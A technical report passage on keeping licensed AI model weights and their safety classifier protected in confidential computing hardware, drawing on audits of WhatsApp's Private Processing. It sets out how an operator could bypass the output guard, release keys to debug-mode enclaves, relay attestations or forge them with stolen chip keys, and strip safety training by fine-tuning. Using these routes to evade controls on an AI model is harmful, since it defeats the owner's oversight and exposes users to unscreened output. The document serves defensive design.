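| AMD SEV-SNP | The host can have the virtual machine's memory decrypted | A debug bit in the guest policy | Any policy that permits debugging |
| Intel TDX | The host can read and change memory and processor state | A debug bit in the virtual machine's attributes | Any report with that bit set |
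| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The host can read the enclave's console | Image measurements that are all zeros | All-zero measurements |
| Google Confidential Space | The operator can log in to the virtual machine | A debug-status field in the attestation token | Any status except disabled since startup |
| NVIDIA H100 | Profiling tools work, without the full protections | Evidence about the GPU, separate from the processor's report | A GPU in development mode, or one whose mode is unproven |

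AMD's guest policy is a set of restrictions that the operator sets at launch and the processor's firmware enforces. The operator has to restart the virtual machine to turn debugging on, and the next attestation will include the new policy. But AMD and Intel report the debug bit separately from the measurement, which is a hash of the software. The same image can therefore produce the same measurement with debugging on or off, and a key service that compares only measurements will accept both.

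Every AWS enclave in debug mode reports the same all-zero measurements. These fail an ordinary comparison with the reference values, unless someone has added zeros to those values to make a test work. That would be a serious mistake, because the key service could no longer distinguish the approved program from one that the operator wrote.

To check a GPU, an owner depends heavily on the vendor's own software. Bakos Lang and colleagues noted in 2025 that NVIDIA had not published the details of how its attestation works.

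WhatsApp's phones already rejected debug mode when Trail of Bits reviewed the service. Finding TOB-WAPI-9 concerned other fields of AMD's guest policy that the phones did not check. One controls whether the host can use the processor's power-measurement facility, whose readings can leak information about a computation. Hess and colleagues rated the finding informational. They recommended that the phones require a safe value for every security-relevant field where possible, and that Meta check AMD's specification for changes after each firmware patch. Meta replied that its kernel did not support most of the remaining restrictions and that it was working with vendors to add them. The reviewers marked the finding partially resolved. A key service for licensed weights could have the same gap, because rejecting debug mode does not turn off a diagnostic facility controlled by a separate bit.

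### Releasing the key to a debug-mode TEE

If the key service accepts an approved image that is running in AMD's or Intel's debug mode, it sends the data key to a TEE whose memory the host can read. The operator can then copy the key and decrypt the stored weights on any other machine, without the classifier. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also conclude that if a debug-mode enclave can decrypt the weights, they can probably be decrypted outside the TEE as well.

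As with any leaked data key, the owner would have to treat that version of the weights as disclosed, even if the debug session lasted only five minutes. The refusal should therefore be part of the key service's code, because an administrator under pressure to end an outage could relax a setting.

### Shells, consoles and crash dumps

A remote shell lets an engineer type commands into a running machine. Through one, an engineer with full administrator rights inside the TEE could read the weights or stop the classifier without changing the launch measurement.

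A writable file system can make maintenance access easier to abuse. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that WhatsApp's virtual machines covered their entire verified file system with a writable layer, so an attacker who could write files could alter any program until the next restart. They recommended a read-only system with a separate area for files that have to change. The reviewers rated the risk low, and Meta accepted it because an attacker would first need privileged access inside the virtual machine. The main service also runs in a container that limits such access. In a licensed deployment, a maintenance shell could provide the privileged access that Meta assumed an attacker would lack.

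Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest leaving out the control programs that service providers install inside virtual machines. Their example of restricted access is AWS's Nitro System, which AWS designed to give its own staff no access. AWS includes this guarantee in its service terms, and an outside firm has checked it. But the guarantee covers only AWS's staff. If a bank rents the servers and acts as operator, the bank's administrators still decide how each enclave starts, including whether it starts in debug mode.

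A serial console is a text connection between a virtual machine and its host. It was among the interfaces in TOB-WAPI-22, a medium-severity finding that WhatsApp's virtual machines exposed device ports they didn't need. The production image had already turned off automatic login, and its kernel settings kept the startup log off the console. But the host could use other ports to attack device drivers or, in some conditions, to place data in the virtual machine's memory. Meta added a list of permitted ports to its kernel, and the list allows the serial port only in debug mode. Hess and colleagues marked the finding as resolved.

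Crash dumps are copies of memory that a system saves when something fails. A full dump of the memory holding a model would contain all its weights, which occupy 64 gigabytes for a model with 32 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. Even a small dump might contain a private key. WhatsApp's virtual machines created a new connection key every five minutes, but each key's certificate stayed valid for a year, so anyone who obtained an old key could have tried to use it until the certificate expired. Bakos Lang and colleagues knew of no way to extract a key, but Meta still cut the certificates' life to ten minutes.

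The same reviewers warn that error handling in machine-learning software may write fragments of conversations to disk. Their recommended kernel settings include blocking direct access to physical memory from ordinary programs and rebooting immediately after a serious kernel error. Meta applied the recommendations except those that would slow the system substantially for little extra security. A prompt reboot limits what an attacker can do with a damaged system, but it can destroy the evidence engineers need to find the fault. As a compromise, the measured program could export a crash report with an error code, a version number and the place in the program where it stopped, but no memory contents.

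### Performance counters

Performance counters record how often a chip carries out operations such as memory reads. Engineers use them to find slow code, but the counts can also reveal something about the data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list counters and memory dumps as features someone might use to bypass an AI accelerator's protection. They expect the accelerator to disable its debugging and measuring features throughout the computation.

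The software in the TEE should confirm the GPU's mode before it loads the weights, and refuse to load them if it cannot. This matters most where the GPU has no confidential mode of its own and depends on the processor's TEE for protection. Troubleshooting becomes slower as a result. If a customer's unusual workload makes the model run at half speed, engineers can still see how long each request takes, but not which operations on the chip cause the delay.

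### Network interfaces that the service does not need

WhatsApp's design sends all traffic to and from a virtual machine through one local channel, but Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the host could attach a virtual network card, which the virtual machine would start automatically. The card had no IP address but could still send data. In their published test output, one such card had sent 67,536 packets and received none.

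The reviewers rated this finding medium because a network card could help someone move private data out or attack the card's driver. Meta added rules that stop the virtual machine from creating these network devices, and the reviewers marked the finding as fixed. They had also advised blocking other unexpected devices, such as USB devices, but their note on the fix mentions only network cards.

An extra network card creates an output path that the owner's audit may have missed. The card does not bypass a classifier by itself, because some program inside the TEE has to send text through it. But a bug that would otherwise be harmless could release responses through the card before the classifier has checked them.

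On Nitro Enclaves, a file on the host lists the outside services that an enclave may reach. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this list may be too permissive or become outdated as the enclave program changes. Under a licence, the operator controls the host and could edit the file, so the measured program needs its own list of permitted connections and a way to verify who is at the other end.

### Logs that leave the TEE

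Meta filters its service logs before they leave the virtual machine. According to Bakos Lang and colleagues, the filter blocks every message that its rules do not explicitly allow. Developers can allow a message by listing its text as a pattern or by attaching a tag that marks it as safe. The filter also excludes any line with characters outside basic English text, because they may be data that a developer did not write.

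The reviewers found that the filter did not carry out this last rule, which mattered most for tagged messages. If a developer tags the message "request failed" and the program adds the user's text to the end, the filter lets the whole line out. A strict pattern that lists the complete message would not match that line. Meta corrected the filter, and the reviewers marked this low-severity finding as fixed, along with an informational finding titled "Fragile Filtering Approach for Logs".

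Logs can expose responses blocked by a classifier that the licence requires. Programmers often log blocked text to investigate false alarms. If the log includes the full response, the operator can read it even though the user sees only a refusal. The log should contain only a request number, the category and the classifier's score. If the owner needs the text to improve its classifier, and the customer agrees, the program can encrypt the text so that only the owner can read it.

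A limit on log volume protects the weights much better than it protects individual responses. At one megabyte a second, a log channel could carry 64 gigabytes of weights in about 18 hours, while at one kilobyte a second it would need about two years. But a harmful answer of 3,000 characters would take only three seconds even at the lower speed, so the program still has to control what each message contains.

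Monitoring software can also give the host a way in. Trail of Bits found an environment-variable weakness at WhatsApp in which several services read the host's unmeasured file, and one of those services set up a connection for exporting monitoring data. Log exporters and health monitors run inside the same TEE as the model server, so an owner should audit them just as closely.

### Test builds and emergency access

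Engineers may want a build without the classifier for speed tests, or to find out whether the model or the classifier caused a fault. Approval for such a build can remain in place after the test ends.

WhatsApp had a related weakness, TOB-WAPI-20. An outside company keeps public logs of Meta's approved images so that researchers can inspect them, but there were also test logs that nobody monitored. The phones did not check which log an image's proof came from, so an insider could have registered a malicious image in a test log and had phones accept it. Hess and colleagues rated the finding high in severity and marked it as resolved after Meta gave the phones a fixed set of trusted logs. A model owner can similarly separate test from production by keeping test approvals on a key service that has no access to the production keys.

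Production builds can also contain debug features by accident. Bakos Lang and colleagues looked for errors in Meta's build process that might cause this. The owner of a licensed model could add an automatic test that rejects any production image that contains a shell or can start without the classifier.

Emergency access is harder to control because the people who ask for it are under pressure. At 3 a.m. a hospital's administrators may care more about restoring the service than about the licence, and the owner's engineer on call may be reluctant to refuse. The parties should agree on the rules before the first outage. One workable arrangement is:

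| Question | Test build without a classifier | Emergency access to a production service |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves it? | Two of the owner's engineers from different teams | One named person from the owner and one from the operator |
| How long does it last? | Until the end of the planned test | A few hours, with a new approval for any extension |
| Where does it run? | On listed test machines | On the one machine with the fault |
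| Which weights can it open? | Substitute weights only | The licensed weights, with debug mode off and the classifier on |
| What record remains? | The build's measurement, purpose and end date | Every command and result, in a log that the operator cannot edit |

The owner can put these terms in a signed permit that specifies the image's measurement, the machine's chip and the expiry time. The key service checks the permit and records it before releasing a key. The service cannot stop a running program when the permit expires, so the emergency image also needs the protected timer and weight-erasing code that a key lease requires.

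Even a short exemption from screening can affect many requests. If a service spreads 10 million requests a day evenly across 20 machines, exempting one machine for four hours leaves about 83,000 requests unscreened. Engineers who must test the real model without its classifier should do so on the owner's servers, with prompts the owner has chosen.

An agreement might require an independent reviewer to examine each emergency permit within a week. The review would expose an operator that routinely claimed emergencies, though it could not recover responses that had already left the TEE.

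### Removing a facility or switching it off

An image can contain a shell that a setting disables, or no shell at all. If the setting is inside the measured image and the program accepts no other value, the operator cannot simply turn the shell on, but a fault elsewhere in the image might still let someone start it. If the image has no shell, an intruder would have to bring one in or do the same work by other means.

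Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty base image and adding only the libraries the program needs, because unnecessary software and open ports give an attacker more to exploit. The protection of WhatsApp's serial console at first depended on several settings. Hess and colleagues asked Meta to double-check the kernel options that kept the startup log private, and a future build could have changed one of them by mistake. A later block on the port itself added a second barrier.

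Debugging symbols are names that help engineers interpret a crash, so removing them can make faults harder to understand. They can also help an attacker understand a program. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that most of the libraries they checked in WhatsApp's model service still contained these symbols, and recommended removing them. An owner can keep a matching set on its own servers and use it to interpret crash reports from the stripped production image.

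If debugging tools are removed from the measured image, engineers also need a separate debug image, where a fault that depends on timing may disappear because the two images run at different speeds. Removal is still worthwhile for shells and memory-dump tools because either could expose everything. For a less powerful feature, such as extra timing messages that contain no user text, a setting inside the measured image may be enough.

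### Keeping a closed system running

Operators can fairly argue that a system nobody can inspect is harder to keep running. If a hospital's model becomes slow every afternoon, the GPU may be overheating, the queue may be too long, or the classifier may be failing and causing refusals. An engineer could probably tell these apart in minutes on an ordinary server. Even Meta, which promises that its staff cannot read users' messages, wrote an internal design document on logging, remote diagnostics and metrics for its confidential virtual machines.

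Filtered logs help with faults that the developers expected. The program can report temperatures, queue lengths and the number of classifier timeouts without including any prompts. But the message needed to diagnose an unexpected fault may not be on the list of approved log messages. If that list is part of the measured image, adding the message requires a new release and a restart, after which the fault may not recur.

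The owner can also build in a small set of fixed diagnostic commands. An engineer could check how much memory is free, run a network test or restart the classifier, and each command would return a number or a code from a short list. None should accept free text or a file name, because a command that prints any requested file is almost as powerful as a shell. Restarting the classifier is safe only if the program refuses prompts until the classifier is ready again.

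For deeper inspection, the operator can use separate test machines that never receive the licensed weights. The model owner can supply random weights with the same shape as the real ones, which use the same memory and need roughly the same computation. Engineers can then attach debuggers and read crash dumps without exposing anything valuable. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta publish tools for running its images on ordinary cloud services, so that outside researchers could examine them. A model owner could give its operators similar tools.

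Testing with random weights can reproduce many crashes and memory shortages, but not faults that depend on what the model writes. For example, a prompt might produce an endless response that blocks the queue. The owner could investigate on its own servers if the customer sent the prompt, but a customer such as a hospital may be unable to share it because it contains a patient's records. The hospital's engineers would then have to look for a prompt that causes the same fault but contains no patient records.

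## Trust between separately attested components

Measured settings, key leases and restricted maintenance access each protect a single TEE. A large service usually has several, and requests pass between them over a network the operator controls. Even if every TEE runs approved software and presents a valid attestation, the operator may have connected them in a way that leaves out the classifier.

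### Why one service needs several TEEs

Biderman and colleagues explain that even a single model server contains two TEEs, one on the processor and one on the GPU, because the processor handles the plaintext prompt and the model's weights before it launches the heavy computation on the GPU. *C8s* (2026), which describes a confidential version of the cluster-management system Kubernetes, points out that without a confidential mode on the GPU, GPU memory would be the only place where plaintext has no hardware protection. The weights stay in that memory for as long as the model runs.

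Operators use several servers mostly for practical reasons. The component that receives requests and assembles replies needs no GPU, so it can run on a cheaper machine. If the classifier becomes the bottleneck, the operator can add classifier machines without loading another copy of the main model. Separate images also let engineers update one component at a time. Meta logs each component of WhatsApp's Private Processing separately, partly so that outside researchers can focus on what has changed.

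Attestation covers one environment at a time. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) distinguishes establishing an environment's properties from tying those properties to the endpoint that receives the data. An auditor with valid attestations from a request handler, a model server and a classifier knows that three approved programs are running on genuine hardware, but not that the model server's responses go to the classifier, because ordinary attestations do not list a machine's connections.

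### A request through WhatsApp's Private Processing

According to Hess and colleagues, Private Processing had three kinds of confidential virtual machine in early 2025. The Orchestrator received requests from phones and coordinated the work. The LLM Predictor ran the language model, and the Output Guard ran a second model that checked the first one's responses. Each had its own host with an AMD processor, and the predictor and guard also had NVIDIA H100 GPUs. On every host, an ordinary program outside the TEE forwarded encrypted traffic to the virtual machine, so whoever controlled the hosts could influence where a connection went.

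A request to summarise some messages took this path:

1. The phone connected to an orchestrator, checked its attestation and sent the messages.
2. The orchestrator connected to a predictor, checked its attestation and forwarded the text.
3. The predictor's processor passed the text to its GPU and returned the summary to the orchestrator.
4. The orchestrator connected to an output guard, checked its attestation and sent it the summary.
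5. The guard ran its own model on the summary and reported the result.
6. The orchestrator replied to the phone.

These connections use remote-attested TLS, or RA-TLS. TLS encrypts ordinary web traffic, and a server using it identifies itself with a certificate. In RA-TLS, the certificate also contains an attestation, which includes a hash of the public key that secures the connection.

For the whole path to be sound, each component has to verify the next one before sending it anything:

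| Sender | Next component | What the sender must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | Orchestrator | It runs approved orchestrator software and holds the key used on this connection |
| Orchestrator | Predictor | It is an approved predictor with the approved model, and not some other approved machine |
| Predictor's virtual machine | Its GPU | The GPU is genuine, runs approved firmware and has confidential mode on |
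| Orchestrator | Output guard | It is an approved guard with the approved classifier |
| Guard's virtual machine | Its GPU | The same as for the predictor's GPU |

The phone checks only the orchestrator and relies on the orchestrator's measured code to check the other machines, so a mistake in that code affects every later step. In 2025 Meta was considering sending the other machines' measurements to the phone as well. The October 2026 edition of Meta's white paper describes a report that users can export, with security details of every TEE that processed their data. A similar record could help a model owner detect that a guard had been left out, because it would list a predictor but no guard. But the record exists only after the response has arrived, and a user who wanted an unfiltered answer would have no reason to share the record.

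WhatsApp's guard is also an imperfect precedent for a licence. Hess and colleagues describe its purpose as quality validation, and they excluded attempts to bypass it with cleverly written prompts from their review. If the guard were missing, a user might get a poor summary, but nobody else would see the messages. The review therefore provides good evidence about misdirected connections but little about an operator that wants to skip the guard.

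### The October 2026 design

The current white paper describes an orchestrator that combines results from several models, some of which classify their inputs. Its list of logged software includes the orchestrator and the predictor but not an output guard, so it is unclear whether the guard is still a separate machine.

Meta also conceals the size of the traffic between the orchestrator and any classification models, because the size could reveal a classifier's result. If "block" produces a shorter message than "allow", an operator watching the network can tell which wordings pass, even though the messages are encrypted. An owner should therefore make every verdict the same length.

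The more important change concerns which machines accept each other. In finding TOB-WAPI-20, which also covered the acceptance of images from unmonitored test logs, Hess and colleagues reported that the orchestrator could reach a summarisation machine when trying to reach an output guard. Both machines were genuine and approved, so the attestation check passed. In a licensed deployment, the orchestrator would then receive a summary instead of a verdict, and might release the text unscreened if it did not fail closed.

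Meta responded by fixing the set of trusted logs, but one trusted type of machine could still stand in for another. The reviewers recommended that each connection specify the type of machine it requires. The October 2026 edition describes separate policies for each service, based on the path that requests follow. For example, a phone accepts only the software logged for the front end. If Meta applies equally specific policies between its servers, they close the remaining gap.

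The phone can also influence checks on machines it never contacts. With each request, it sends the current time, the minimum firmware versions it accepts and the log-signing keys it trusts. The orchestrator combines these with its own policy, keeping the later time and the higher version numbers, and applies the result to the machines behind it. If the phone requires version 12 of some firmware and the orchestrator requires only version 10, a predictor with version 11 fails the check. In a licensed deployment, the components could likewise require one another to meet the minimum versions they receive from the key service.

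### The GPU attestation that nobody checked

An orchestrator may verify a predictor's processor correctly and still have no evidence about the GPU that does most of the computation. Hess and colleagues found this problem in WhatsApp's model machines and rated it high in severity (TOB-WAPI-28). Meta's design called for the orchestrator to verify reports from the GPUs, but the model machines turned on their GPUs' confidential mode without collecting or checking any attestation from them.

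Meta had no proof that the device was a genuine NVIDIA GPU, that its firmware was approved, or that confidential mode was on. The reviewers considered an insider who attached a device that imitated a protected GPU and could read the data sent to it. For WhatsApp, that data was users' messages, but in a licensed deployment it would include the decrypted weights. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without any safeguards.

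Meta's virtual machines now use NVIDIA's verification software to check the GPUs and the switches between them before the main service starts. The reviewers marked the finding as resolved. At that point, the virtual machine's image contained the expected measurements, and Meta planned to supply them at run time later and check for revoked ones. The reviewers had also recommended examining GPU attestation separately once Meta finished building it.

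In the October 2026 design, Meta downloads the expected measurements from NVIDIA in advance, and the host passes them to the virtual machine at startup. Because they come through the host, the virtual machine has to confirm that NVIDIA issued them. It then compares them with the GPU's signed report and shuts down if any check fails. The checking code also lists the firmware versions that Meta uses in its data centres for the GPU and its switches, and the virtual machine rejects any others. This restriction is useful because the host could pass on a genuine but old list of measurements that approves firmware with a known flaw.

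The reviewers suggested putting the expected GPU measurements and certificates in the orchestrator, but Meta placed the check in the machine that contains the GPU. The orchestrator therefore does not need the GPU's report. It can rely on the predictor's measurement, which identifies a program that will not start without a valid GPU. An owner who uses this arrangement should confirm that a failed GPU check stops the program.

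### Binding a processor and a GPU into one session

The processor and the GPU come from different manufacturers and have separate signing keys. *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a system for confidential AI, treats their attestations as two separate flows, each ending in its own signed report. If the key service receives only these two reports, it can verify each one but not that both chips are in the same server. The GPU report could come from a protected GPU elsewhere, while the processor sends the weights to an unprotected one.

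Software inside the confidential virtual machine makes the connection. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, describes the checks:

1. The GPU presents a certificate that identifies it as an authentic NVIDIA device. The verifier uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, so a compromised driver cannot substitute another.
2. The GPU signs a report with a key derived from a secret in the chip and measurements of its firmware.
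3. The verifier checks the signature and compares each measurement in the report with a list of accepted values.
4. If everything matches, the software can set the GPU to "ready".

The virtual machine's driver and the GPU communicate over an encrypted session based on SPDM, a standard for authenticating devices and protecting communication with them. If the operator later connected a different device, it would not have the session's keys.

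It is less clear how strictly the GPU enforces this sequence. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the GPU as releasing its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. But WhatsApp's model machines had confidential mode on without verifying any GPU attestation. An owner should therefore rely on the measured software to perform the check, rather than on the GPU to guarantee it.

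*C8s* calls the processor the trust anchor for the pair. Its attestation identifies the software in the virtual machine, and that software has checked the GPU. The key service can obtain more direct evidence if the processor signs a reference to the GPU's report. Let n be the key service's random number, P the virtual machine's public key and G the GPU's signed report. The software places

u = Hash(n, P, G)

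in the data field of the processor's attestation and sends G alongside. The key service recomputes u and verifies both signatures. If someone replaces G with a report from another GPU, the hash no longer matches.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) follows the same principle by placing the NVIDIA report and machine details in the data field of an Intel processor's attestation. This shows which GPU report the software collected. It does not show that the software sends its work to that GPU, so the measured code must also use the GPU it checked.

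Servers with several GPUs also need to protect NVLink, the NVIDIA connection that carries data between GPUs. Meta acknowledges that this link is unencrypted on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so someone could intercept data between two GPUs that had both passed attestation. Meta considers this difficult because the link is very fast and nobody sells equipment for reading it. The Blackwell generation encrypts the link, so the owner of the weights could require either a single GPU or hardware with encrypted links.

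### What combined attestation adds

A combined attestation gives the verifier one signed statement covering several components. In *OpenPcc*, the server sends its processor and GPU evidence to an Intel attestation service, which returns one signed token for both. The token is also bound to the server's public key, so an operator cannot attest one server and use a different one to read the traffic.

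Getting a token took about two seconds in the prototype, and checking it took 1.5 milliseconds. Each token lasts five minutes. Attestation adds about 22 milliseconds per request when a server reuses one token for 100 requests, and less than 4 milliseconds when it reuses one for 1,000.

The verifier still needs a strict policy. The *OpenPcc* client accepts a processor whose firmware status is "out of date". The paper's security analysis describes measurements that cover the kernel and the application, but its implementation section names only one measurement of the virtual machine's software, which covers the firmware. A model owner would need current firmware and a measurement that also covers the classifier and the code that calls it.

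The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is still developing standards for combined attestation. Its existing attestation architecture, as quoted by Richardson (2026), defines a composite device as one that a verifier can trust only after appraising all its parts. Richardson adds that the verifier must understand what shows that each part's evidence is recent, since a processor report made a second ago could contain a GPU report from last month.

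*An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026) proposes a common format in which one component, such as the server's own security chip, signs a token containing its measurements and a hash of each device's evidence. The original evidence travels alongside the token so the verifier can examine every device. On a server with eight GPUs, the token would contain eight hashes, and swapping one GPU's evidence would cause a mismatch. A related proposal, *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), covers the evidence that a device such as a GPU gives to the virtual machine that will use it.

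All three documents are drafts. Sun and colleagues, who work at Microsoft and NVIDIA, published the first version of theirs on 1 September 2026. For now, an owner would have to use vendor-specific formats. The proposed token would also cover only one platform. An orchestrator, a predictor and a guard on separate servers would each have their own token, so they would still need to verify one another.

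### A model server that answers any attested caller

In one possible deployment, an orchestrator, a model server and a guard each run in their own confidential virtual machine. The approved orchestrator sends every response to the guard before releasing it. The model server requires callers to present a valid hardware attestation, but does not check their measurements against a list of approved ones.

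The operator can start another program in a genuine TEE and connect it to the model server. That program's attestation is valid, so the model server responds, and the program passes the response to a user without contacting the guard. The guard is still running, and all three approved programs still match their reference values. The key service also acted correctly, because the model server is the program the owner approved.

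| Model server's rule | Approved orchestrator calls | Caller without a guard calls |
|---|---|---|
| Answer anyone with a valid attestation | Guard screens the response | Caller gets an unscreened response |
| Answer only approved orchestrators | Guard screens the response | Model server refuses |
| Also encrypt responses for the guard | Guard screens the response | Model server refuses, and any response sent by mistake is unreadable |

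In the verification steps that Meta describes for WhatsApp, the side that opens a connection checks the side that answers. This protects a user's messages, since the sender knows where they are going. WhatsApp has less need to restrict callers, because a rogue caller that submitted its own text to the predictor would not learn anyone else's. With licensed weights, the danger also comes from the caller, so each side needs to verify the other, which is called mutual attestation.

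Meta's threat model includes insiders who contact the machines behind the orchestrator directly, and Meta's response is to limit and review the ways into those machines. In related advice, Hess and colleagues said that containers inside a virtual machine should respond only to requests from an approved list of internal sources.

**Fixing the permitted peers.** The list of permitted callers has to be in measured code, or the operator could add a program to it. If every image contains the measurements of the others, however, nobody can build them. Write C for a component's code and h for its measurement:

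h(orchestrator) = Hash(C(orchestrator), h(model server))

h(model server) = Hash(C(model server), h(orchestrator))

Two images cannot each contain the other's measurement, because each measurement would depend on the other. The images can instead contain the owner's public key and the role each peer must have, such as "guard". The owner then signs a list that assigns approved measurements to roles. Meta's separate logs for its components serve a similar purpose.

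As with other signed files, the components have to reject old versions of the list. They also have to check each other's settings, which the measurements may not cover.

Updates complicate trust between components. If the owner approves two releases of each of the three components during a changeover, the releases can combine in eight ways. A new orchestrator might misread the old guard's verdicts. The owner can test all eight combinations, or give each complete set one release number and require components to accept only peers with the same number. Matching sets are simpler to reason about, but the operator then needs enough spare machines to run both sets until the changeover is complete.

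After checking a caller's attestation, the model server must confirm that the attestation contains the public key securing the connection. Otherwise an approved orchestrator could supply the attestation while another program used the connection. The orchestrator and the guard need to make the same check on their own callers.

**Encrypting the model's output for the guard.** Even an approved orchestrator may have a bug that occasionally skips the guard. The model server can prevent this from exposing a response by encrypting it with the guard's public key, P(guard). For prompt x, response r and request number n, it sends the orchestrator

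c = E(P(guard); n, x, r)

The orchestrator cannot read c, so it has to forward c to the guard. The guard decrypts it, checks the response together with its prompt, and returns the text only if the response passes. If the orchestrator skips the guard, it has no readable text to send to the user.

The model server must verify the guard's attestation itself before using P(guard). If it accepted whatever key the orchestrator supplied, a faulty or malicious orchestrator could provide its own key and read the response. The model server must also have no other way to send out text.

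This makes the software more complicated, because the model server now needs code to recognize the guard and handle its key changes. The added computation is small. *OpenPcc* measured less than a millisecond of cryptography per request, far less time than a language model takes to write a paragraph.

### Relayed evidence

A genuine, recent attestation can still come from a machine other than the caller. When the model server sends a caller a random number, the caller might forward it to an approved orchestrator, obtain an attestation that contains the number, and present that attestation as its own. The random number prevents the caller from reusing an old attestation, but the orchestrator has just produced this one.

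*TEE Anchor* (2026) contrasts weak designs, which put only a random number in the attestation, with more robust ones that include something specific to the connection, such as the server's certificate. If the attestation contains only the random number, any intermediary can relay it. If it contains Hash(n, P), where n is the random number and P is the approved orchestrator's public key, the intermediary also needs the matching private key. If the intermediary connects with its own key, the model server refuses the connection because that key doesn't match the one in the attestation.

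An intermediary can still forward a whole connection without decrypting it. This does not weaken the safeguards, because the intermediary handles only encrypted data and cannot insert requests. In tests of *OpenPcc*, the gateway that routed requests ran outside any TEE for this reason.

The verifier also has to know which parts of a certificate the attestation protects. An RA-TLS certificate is self-signed, meaning the TEE signs it with its own key instead of having an outside authority sign it. Hess and colleagues warned that many TLS libraries don't check this signature, so someone might alter fields the attestation doesn't protect, such as those that identify the machine. The October 2026 edition of Meta's white paper lists this signature among the verifier's required checks. Meta's design also includes a hash of the supporting evidence in the processor's signed report, so any alteration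 to that evidence would show.

Some systems use a separate program to produce the evidence, which might be on another machine. *PRA-TLS* (2026) addresses this with a key that two TEEs can both derive only if they are on the same machine and use the same derivation rules. The TEE beside the evidence program encrypts the verifier's random number with this key, and the application's TEE tries to decrypt it. If the request went to a different machine, the keys differ and decryption fails. This check is unnecessary when the software that creates the connection's key also requests the attestation inside the same virtual machine.

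Network addresses provide a weaker check. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, all later attestation requests from a virtual machine must come from the same internet address, which makes it harder to move the machine or replay its messages from elsewhere. But the operator of a licensed deployment controls the network and may be able to give that address to another machine. An owner could record addresses to help catch mistakes, but should rely on the key for proof.

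Binding the key to the attestation also fails if someone has extracted the private key from a genuine TEE. *TEE Anchor* therefore adds proof that the machine belongs to a trusted organisation, so a verifier accepts attestations from fewer machines.

### One large TEE or several small ones

Most of these checks become unnecessary if the request handler, model and guard all run in one confidential virtual machine, because the operator then has no connection between them to redirect. One measurement can cover all three programs and the order in which they run.

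The disadvantage is that more code has to be trustworthy. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* notes that confidential virtual machines are convenient because an existing operating system and its applications can move into one without redesign. But all of that software then shares an environment with the decrypted weights, so a flaw in the code that reads uploaded documents might let an intruder copy the weights or disable the guard. If that code is in a separate orchestrator, the same flaw could expose users' prompts, but the intruder would still have to break into another machine to reach the weights.

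| | One large TEE | Several small TEEs |
|---|---|---|
| Code near the weights | All of it | Only the model server and what it needs |
| Connections to verify | Processor to GPU | Processor to GPU, and each machine to its peers |
| Updating the guard | New measurement for the whole image | New guard image and a new list of peers |
| Adding capacity | Another complete copy | More of whichever component is short |

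If k components all communicate and verify each other in both directions, they need k(k − 1) checks, which is 6 for three components and 20 for five. Real services need fewer because most pairs of components have no reason to communicate. A design that blocks unnecessary connections is also easier to audit.

Meta's containers within each virtual machine are a weaker barrier. Besides the risk of escape, Hess and colleagues warned that someone who took over an application could interfere with its responses to other users without leaving the container. An owner should therefore not treat a container as a substitute for a separate TEE.

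For a licence, the connection between the model and the guard matters most. Running both in one TEE puts that connection out of the operator's reach, while a separate orchestrator keeps the code that handles uploads and user accounts away from the weights. If the guard is too large to fit beside the model, or several model servers have to share it, the owner can run it on another machine and have each model server encrypt its output for the guard. This gives similar protection against a faulty orchestrator, but the owner has more code to audit and more keys to manage.

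## Extracting the weights from protected hardware

Every check described so far depends on the weights being readable only inside an approved TEE. An operator that obtains a plaintext copy can run it on an ordinary server without a classifier, usage limits or logs. The copy also keeps working after a key lease ends, because the code that erases the weights is part of the approved program. The owner could go to court, but would first have to discover the copy.

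Most thieves would also need expensive hardware to run the model. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up 1 terabyte, so storing them in GPU memory would require thirteen 80-gigabyte GPUs. The operator of a licensed deployment already has GPUs that can run the model, and can restart them with confidential mode off.

The refusals trained into the model would offer little protection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which ten training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. It also cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples can remove such safeguards in minutes. Retraining a trillion-parameter model would cost far more, but an operator that can host the model could presumably afford it.

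### Reading the weights or obtaining a key

An attacker can read the weights from memory or obtain a secret that unlocks the encrypted copy. The operator already stores that copy, so a small secret can be as valuable as the weights.

| What the operator obtains | Approximate size | What it can then do |
|---|---|---|
| The weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 TB | Run the model anywhere |
| The data key | 32 bytes | Decrypt the weights it already stores |
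| A chip's attestation key | Under 100 bytes | Present any machine as an approved TEE |

The attestation key is the most powerful of these. Someone who holds it can sign the approved measurement together with their own public key on a machine with no protection. The signature is valid and the measurement is correct, so the key service releases the data key.

Adding a random number to each request does not stop a forger who has a stolen signing key, because the forger can sign a new statement every time. Using a fresh data key for each model version doesn't help either, since the forger can request each new key. The key service has to stop trusting the chip whose signing key was stolen. Pattern Labs and Anthropic class a stolen signing key as a systemic risk, meaning one that an inference system inherits from its underlying technology, however carefully the owner writes its own software.

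### Forged attestation on AMD processors

In AMD's SEV-SNP, a small security processor inside the main chip signs the attestations. Its signing key depends on the firmware version, so that a flaw in old firmware cannot produce a signature for newer firmware. Each chip has a root secret S. In simplified form, the secret for firmware version v, from 0 to 255, is

T(v) = Hash applied 255 − v times to S

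The secret for version 12 takes 243 rounds of hashing, and the one for version 10 takes 245. Anyone with the version 12 secret can hash it twice to get the version 10 secret, but nobody can reverse the hash to go from 10 to 12. Anyone with S can compute the secret for every version.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recovered S from Milan, AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, using only software on a machine whose host software and firmware storage they controlled. They could then forge valid attestations for any firmware version. A hosting operator has the same control over its own servers, so it would not need to open one.

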